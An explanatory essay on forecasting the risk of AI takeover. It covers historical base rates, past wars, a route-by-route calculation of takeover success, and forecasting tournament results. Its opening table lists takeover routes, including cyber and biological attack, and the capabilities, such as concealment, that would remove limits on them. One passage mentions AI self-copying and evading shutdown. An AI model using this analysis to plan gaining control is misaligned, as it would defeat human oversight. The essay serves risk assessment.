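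| Limit | Battle | Persuasion | Economic dependence | Cyber attack | Biological attack | Capability that would largely remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Strong | Weak | Strong at first, then weaker | Moderate | Strong | Robots that can run and expand the whole supply chain |
| Holding what is seized | Strong | Weak while people stay convinced | Weak while people need the systems | Strong | Strong | Automated surveillance and policing, or no need for human labour |
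| Coalitions | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Concealment, or reliable agreements among AI systems |
| Friction | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Fast observation and revision, without failures that alert people |
| Incomplete victory | Moderate | Moderate | Weak once people lose the skills to manage alone | Strong | Moderate | Permanent control of chips and energy, with aims that stay the same |

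## How much weight should a forecaster give to past wars?

Past wars should strongly affect a forecast of AI takeover only if fighting is likely to decide the outcome. If AI systems would mostly gain control in other ways, even a large change in their odds of winning a battle barely changes the total risk of takeover. Forecasters who estimate this risk from history have mostly used comparisons other than wars, such as what humans did to other species, and their estimates can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

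### Base rates from six kinds of history

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), made the fullest attempt so far to estimate the risk from reference classes. He wanted priors, meaning starting estimates that people can adjust for whatever else they know about AI. He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, and the share of the resources now available to people that it comes to control. These are his average figures for a period of fifty years:

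| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | – |

He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the others.

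Some of these figures depend heavily on how one counts. Freitas-Groff looked at inventions that might once have seemed able to kill everyone. None has, so the estimate uses a standard formula for events that have never happened, 1 ÷ (2 + 2n), where n is the number of such inventions. This gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction if one counts nine broad kinds of invention, but 0.6 per cent if one counts about 80 separate inventions.

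The 31 per cent in the table comes from extrapolating how much work machines will be able to do, which Freitas-Groff calls naive and probably unrealistic. The figure also measures work rather than control, and a machine can do most of the work in a task without making decisions, as a washing machine does with laundry.

Freitas-Groff's estimates varied with how he combined the classes. The chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of resources controlled by AI ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. His averages were 0.03 to 4 per cent for extinction and 16 to 26 per cent for control. The averages for extinction differ so much because he used two kinds of average. If one class implies a 10 per cent risk and another implies 0.001 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. Grilo's estimates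 of extinction through war had the same weakness, depending more on the method of averaging than on the data.

The range of 5 to 60 per cent includes cases in which people are happy for AI systems to manage a large share of the world's resources, so it is not the chance of a takeover. Freitas-Groff thinks the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of human power lies between his two ranges.

### When a more capable species arrives

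For the species class, Freitas-Groff asked how many other species died out after a much more capable one appeared. The highest figures come from humans' effect on megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. About half of megafauna species died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after people reached them.

Humans are not the only intelligent animals, though, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had wiped out another species. He therefore also spread the human figure over wider groups:

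- For humans alone, 50 per cent of megafauna species died out.
- For an average great ape, of which there are eight species, the figure is 6.25 per cent.
- For an average primate, of which there are about 450 species, it is 0.11 per cent.

Someone who thinks a superhuman AI would be like humans will start from a risk more than 400 times as high as someone who thinks it would be like a typical primate. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are an exception among primates but also the most intelligent primates, so a superhuman AI could be more dangerous to humans than humans were to mammoths.

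It also matters which victims resemble humanity. Freitas-Groff projects that about 16 per cent of mammal species, large and small, will be extinct within a century. Large animals breed slowly, and many had small populations. People also breed slowly, but there are eight billion of them, spread across every continent, and they can recognise a threat and organise against it.

Freitas-Groff argues that the animal cases are relevant even though hunting and disease killed the animals and AI might use other means. He says that in each case a species expanded without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear AI systems would do. He adds that most arguments for worrying about AI are about intelligence in general, so they should also hold for intelligent animals. The comparison is therefore a fair test of those arguments, but it gives only a rough estimate.

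The speed of humans' arrival seems to have mattered. Humans wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. One explanation is that animals in Africa and Eurasia had time to adapt as humans became better hunters. This explanation implies that people would be safer if AI systems overtook them gradually.

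Only the species class can produce an extinction risk well above 10 per cent without extreme assumptions, and only if the forecaster focuses on humans and megafauna. The high figures for AI control come from other sources, mainly forecasts of AI's share of the economy and the large share of resources that governments and companies hold.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this use of reference classes. They argue that the fall of the Soviet Union resembled earlier events far more than extinction through AI would, and they list animal extinctions among the failed attempts to find a reference class. Freitas-Groff accepts that his classes fit loosely and offers them as a starting point. His classes are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to a high or low estimate than for choosing between the estimates.

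### What adding wars would change

Wars between states are not one of the six classes. War appears only within the class of known extinction threats, as the chance that a nuclear war or a wartime biological attack ends civilisation or kills everyone. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses two classes, species extinctions and events that killed a significant share of humanity. The Second World War would belong in the second class because of its death toll, regardless of who won.

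Suppose someone added wars to Freitas-Groff's estimate of AI control and gave them a quarter of the total weight. His ordinary average was about 16 per cent, and the rate at which weaker states win depends on the measure of weakness:

| Rate used for wars | New average |
|---|---|
| 20% (fewer weapons) | 17% |
| 31% (fewer net resources) | 20% |
| 50% (Biddle's reading of the gross measures) | 24.5% |

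Wars would change the estimate by between 1 and 8.5 points, which is small compared with a range of 5 to 60 per cent.

Past wars could matter more for estimates of extinction. If a new war starts every two years, Braumoeller's odds imply about a 0.75 per cent chance over fifty years of a war that kills eight billion people. The highest figure in Freitas-Groff's class of known threats is 0.056 per cent. But Grilo's odds imply a chance of practically zero, so an estimate that included wars would depend on which odds the forecaster used.

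Wars are better evidence about what happens if AI systems and people fight than about an entire takeover, of which fighting is one part. Averaging reference classes also obscures this difference, because it treats each class as a rival model of the entire takeover.

### A calculation by route

A forecaster can keep the parts separate by working out the chance of success for each route:

chance that an attempt succeeds = sum over routes of (chance that the attempt uses the route × chance of success on that route)

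Suppose attempts by any route other than battle succeed 20 per cent of the time. One forecaster thinks AI systems would be hopelessly outmatched in battle and gives them a 5 per cent chance of winning. Another bases the estimate on the record of weaker states in past wars and gives them a 30 per cent chance.

| Share of attempts that use battle | Total if battle succeeds 5% of the time | Total if battle succeeds 30% of the time | Difference |
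|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 21% | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 14% | 24% | 10 points |
| 90% | 6.5% | 29% | 22.5 points |

Years of research on military history could change the forecast by only 2.5 percentage points if battle accounts for a tenth of attempts, but would be very valuable if battle accounts for nine tenths.

A low share for battle seems more plausible, at least for AI systems that can choose another route. They have no armies at present, and supply problems, coalitions and friction would restrict them most in battle. But a military AI system that already commanded thousands of drones might find battle easier than persuasion.

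AI systems may choose their route, so the chance that they fight may depend on the chance that fighting would succeed. Suppose half of all attempts would use battle, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and the rest would use other routes, with a 20 per cent chance. The overall chance of success is then 25 per cent. If new evidence shows that battle works only 5 per cent of the time, the overall chance falls to 12.5 per cent if the AI systems that would have fought still do, but only to 20 per cent if they switch to the other routes. Evidence that humans would win a war is therefore less reassuring if the AI systems have seen it too.

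The formula also shows how much a forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI, so a single probability can mislead. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. A forecaster can report both a belief of 1 in 6 that a star will come up and a plausibility of 4 in 6.

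Suppose a forecaster accepts 5 to 30 per cent for battle and knows nothing about the other routes:

- If battle accounts for a tenth of attempts, the total could be anywhere from 0.5 to 93 per cent.
- If it accounts for nine tenths, the total is between 4.5 and 37 per cent.

In the first case, the record of wars has ruled out almost nothing.

### When the fighting comes last

Assigning each attempt to one route hides the possibility that another route ends in battle, as it did for the East India Company in Bengal. AI systems that had gained influence through persuasion or economic dependence might also have to fight if people tried to take back control.

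Suppose 10 per cent of attempts use battle from the start, and 40 per cent of the rest lead to a fight that decides the outcome. Battle then decides 10 + 36 = 46 per cent of all attempts. Raising the AI systems' chance of winning in battle from 5 to 30 per cent would add 11.5 percentage points to their overall chance of success, compared with 2.5 points if battle decided only the first 10 per cent of attempts.

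Wars therefore deserve more weight than the first calculation suggests, but the success rate of weaker states would often be the wrong rate to use. By the time people resisted, the AI systems might be running the factories, the power grid and much of the army's equipment. If the AI systems were the stronger side, their chance of winning would be closer to 80 per cent, the share of bilateral wars won by the side with more weapons. For the 36 per cent of attempts that end in a fight, using 80 per cent instead of 30 would add 18 percentage points to the total. A forecaster would learn more from working out which side would be stronger when people resisted than from refining the rate at which weak states win.

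The calculation also assumes that AI systems attempt to take control. A forecaster still has to estimate how likely such an attempt is, and add the chance that people lose control gradually without any system planning it. Wars between states provide little evidence about either probability.

### Why sceptical and worried forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade each other. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent.

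*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls where they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, partly because governments had begun to take the risk more seriously.

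According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. One worried expert lowered their forecast after learning more about how often those species had died out, so evidence about a base rate can change minds when people already accept the comparison.

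The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the worried side needs such arguments because it is predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that needing long arguments doesn't make them more reliable, and that it was a bad sign that these had failed to persuade people with good track records.

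In these forecasts, a catastrophe means extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years. This is much narrower than a takeover, since AI systems that ruled over a comfortable human population would not count. One worried participant lowered their forecast because they had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

In a question closer to takeover, the institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, regardless of whether that would be bad. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

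Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

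By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred on four tests an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given it 24.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3 per cent likely.

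Superforecasters and experts both expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts on the experts' own subjects. Individual forecasters also did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

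Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
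|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

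Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Extrapolating a trend therefore requires choosing which years to include, which is much like choosing a reference class.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

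### Why those errors don't settle the dispute

A sceptic who underestimated AI progress may still be right about takeover. In 2023 the sceptics already gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, close to the worried group's 88 per cent. If the sceptics became certain of this and changed nothing else, their forecast of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12 to about 0.13 per cent.

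Faster progress could still bring forward the risks the sceptics foresaw. They gave a 30 per cent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. If that risk were spread evenly, about 2 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, or about 12 if everything happened five times as fast. The forecasting errors are therefore a problem for anyone who is confident mainly because they think the world changes slowly. But test scores have risen much faster than the economy has changed, and it is not obvious which is the better guide to how quickly AI systems could gain power.

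The groups disagreed more about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. FrontierMath scores and the absence of a catastrophe so far have little bearing on these questions. If the worried group's 20 per cent probability were spread evenly up to 2100, only about 1 percentage point would fall before the end of 2026, so both groups would have expected no catastrophe by now.

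The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether its more accurate forecasters held different views on existential risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The evidence is limited to 38 questions over about three years, but it doesn't support adopting the long-term views of whoever was right about recent AI progress.

AI systems may soon help with such forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, however, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Researchers are still measuring how much they have improved. The calculation by route consists almost entirely of conditional questions, such as whether an AI system would succeed if it tried to win over an army's officers.
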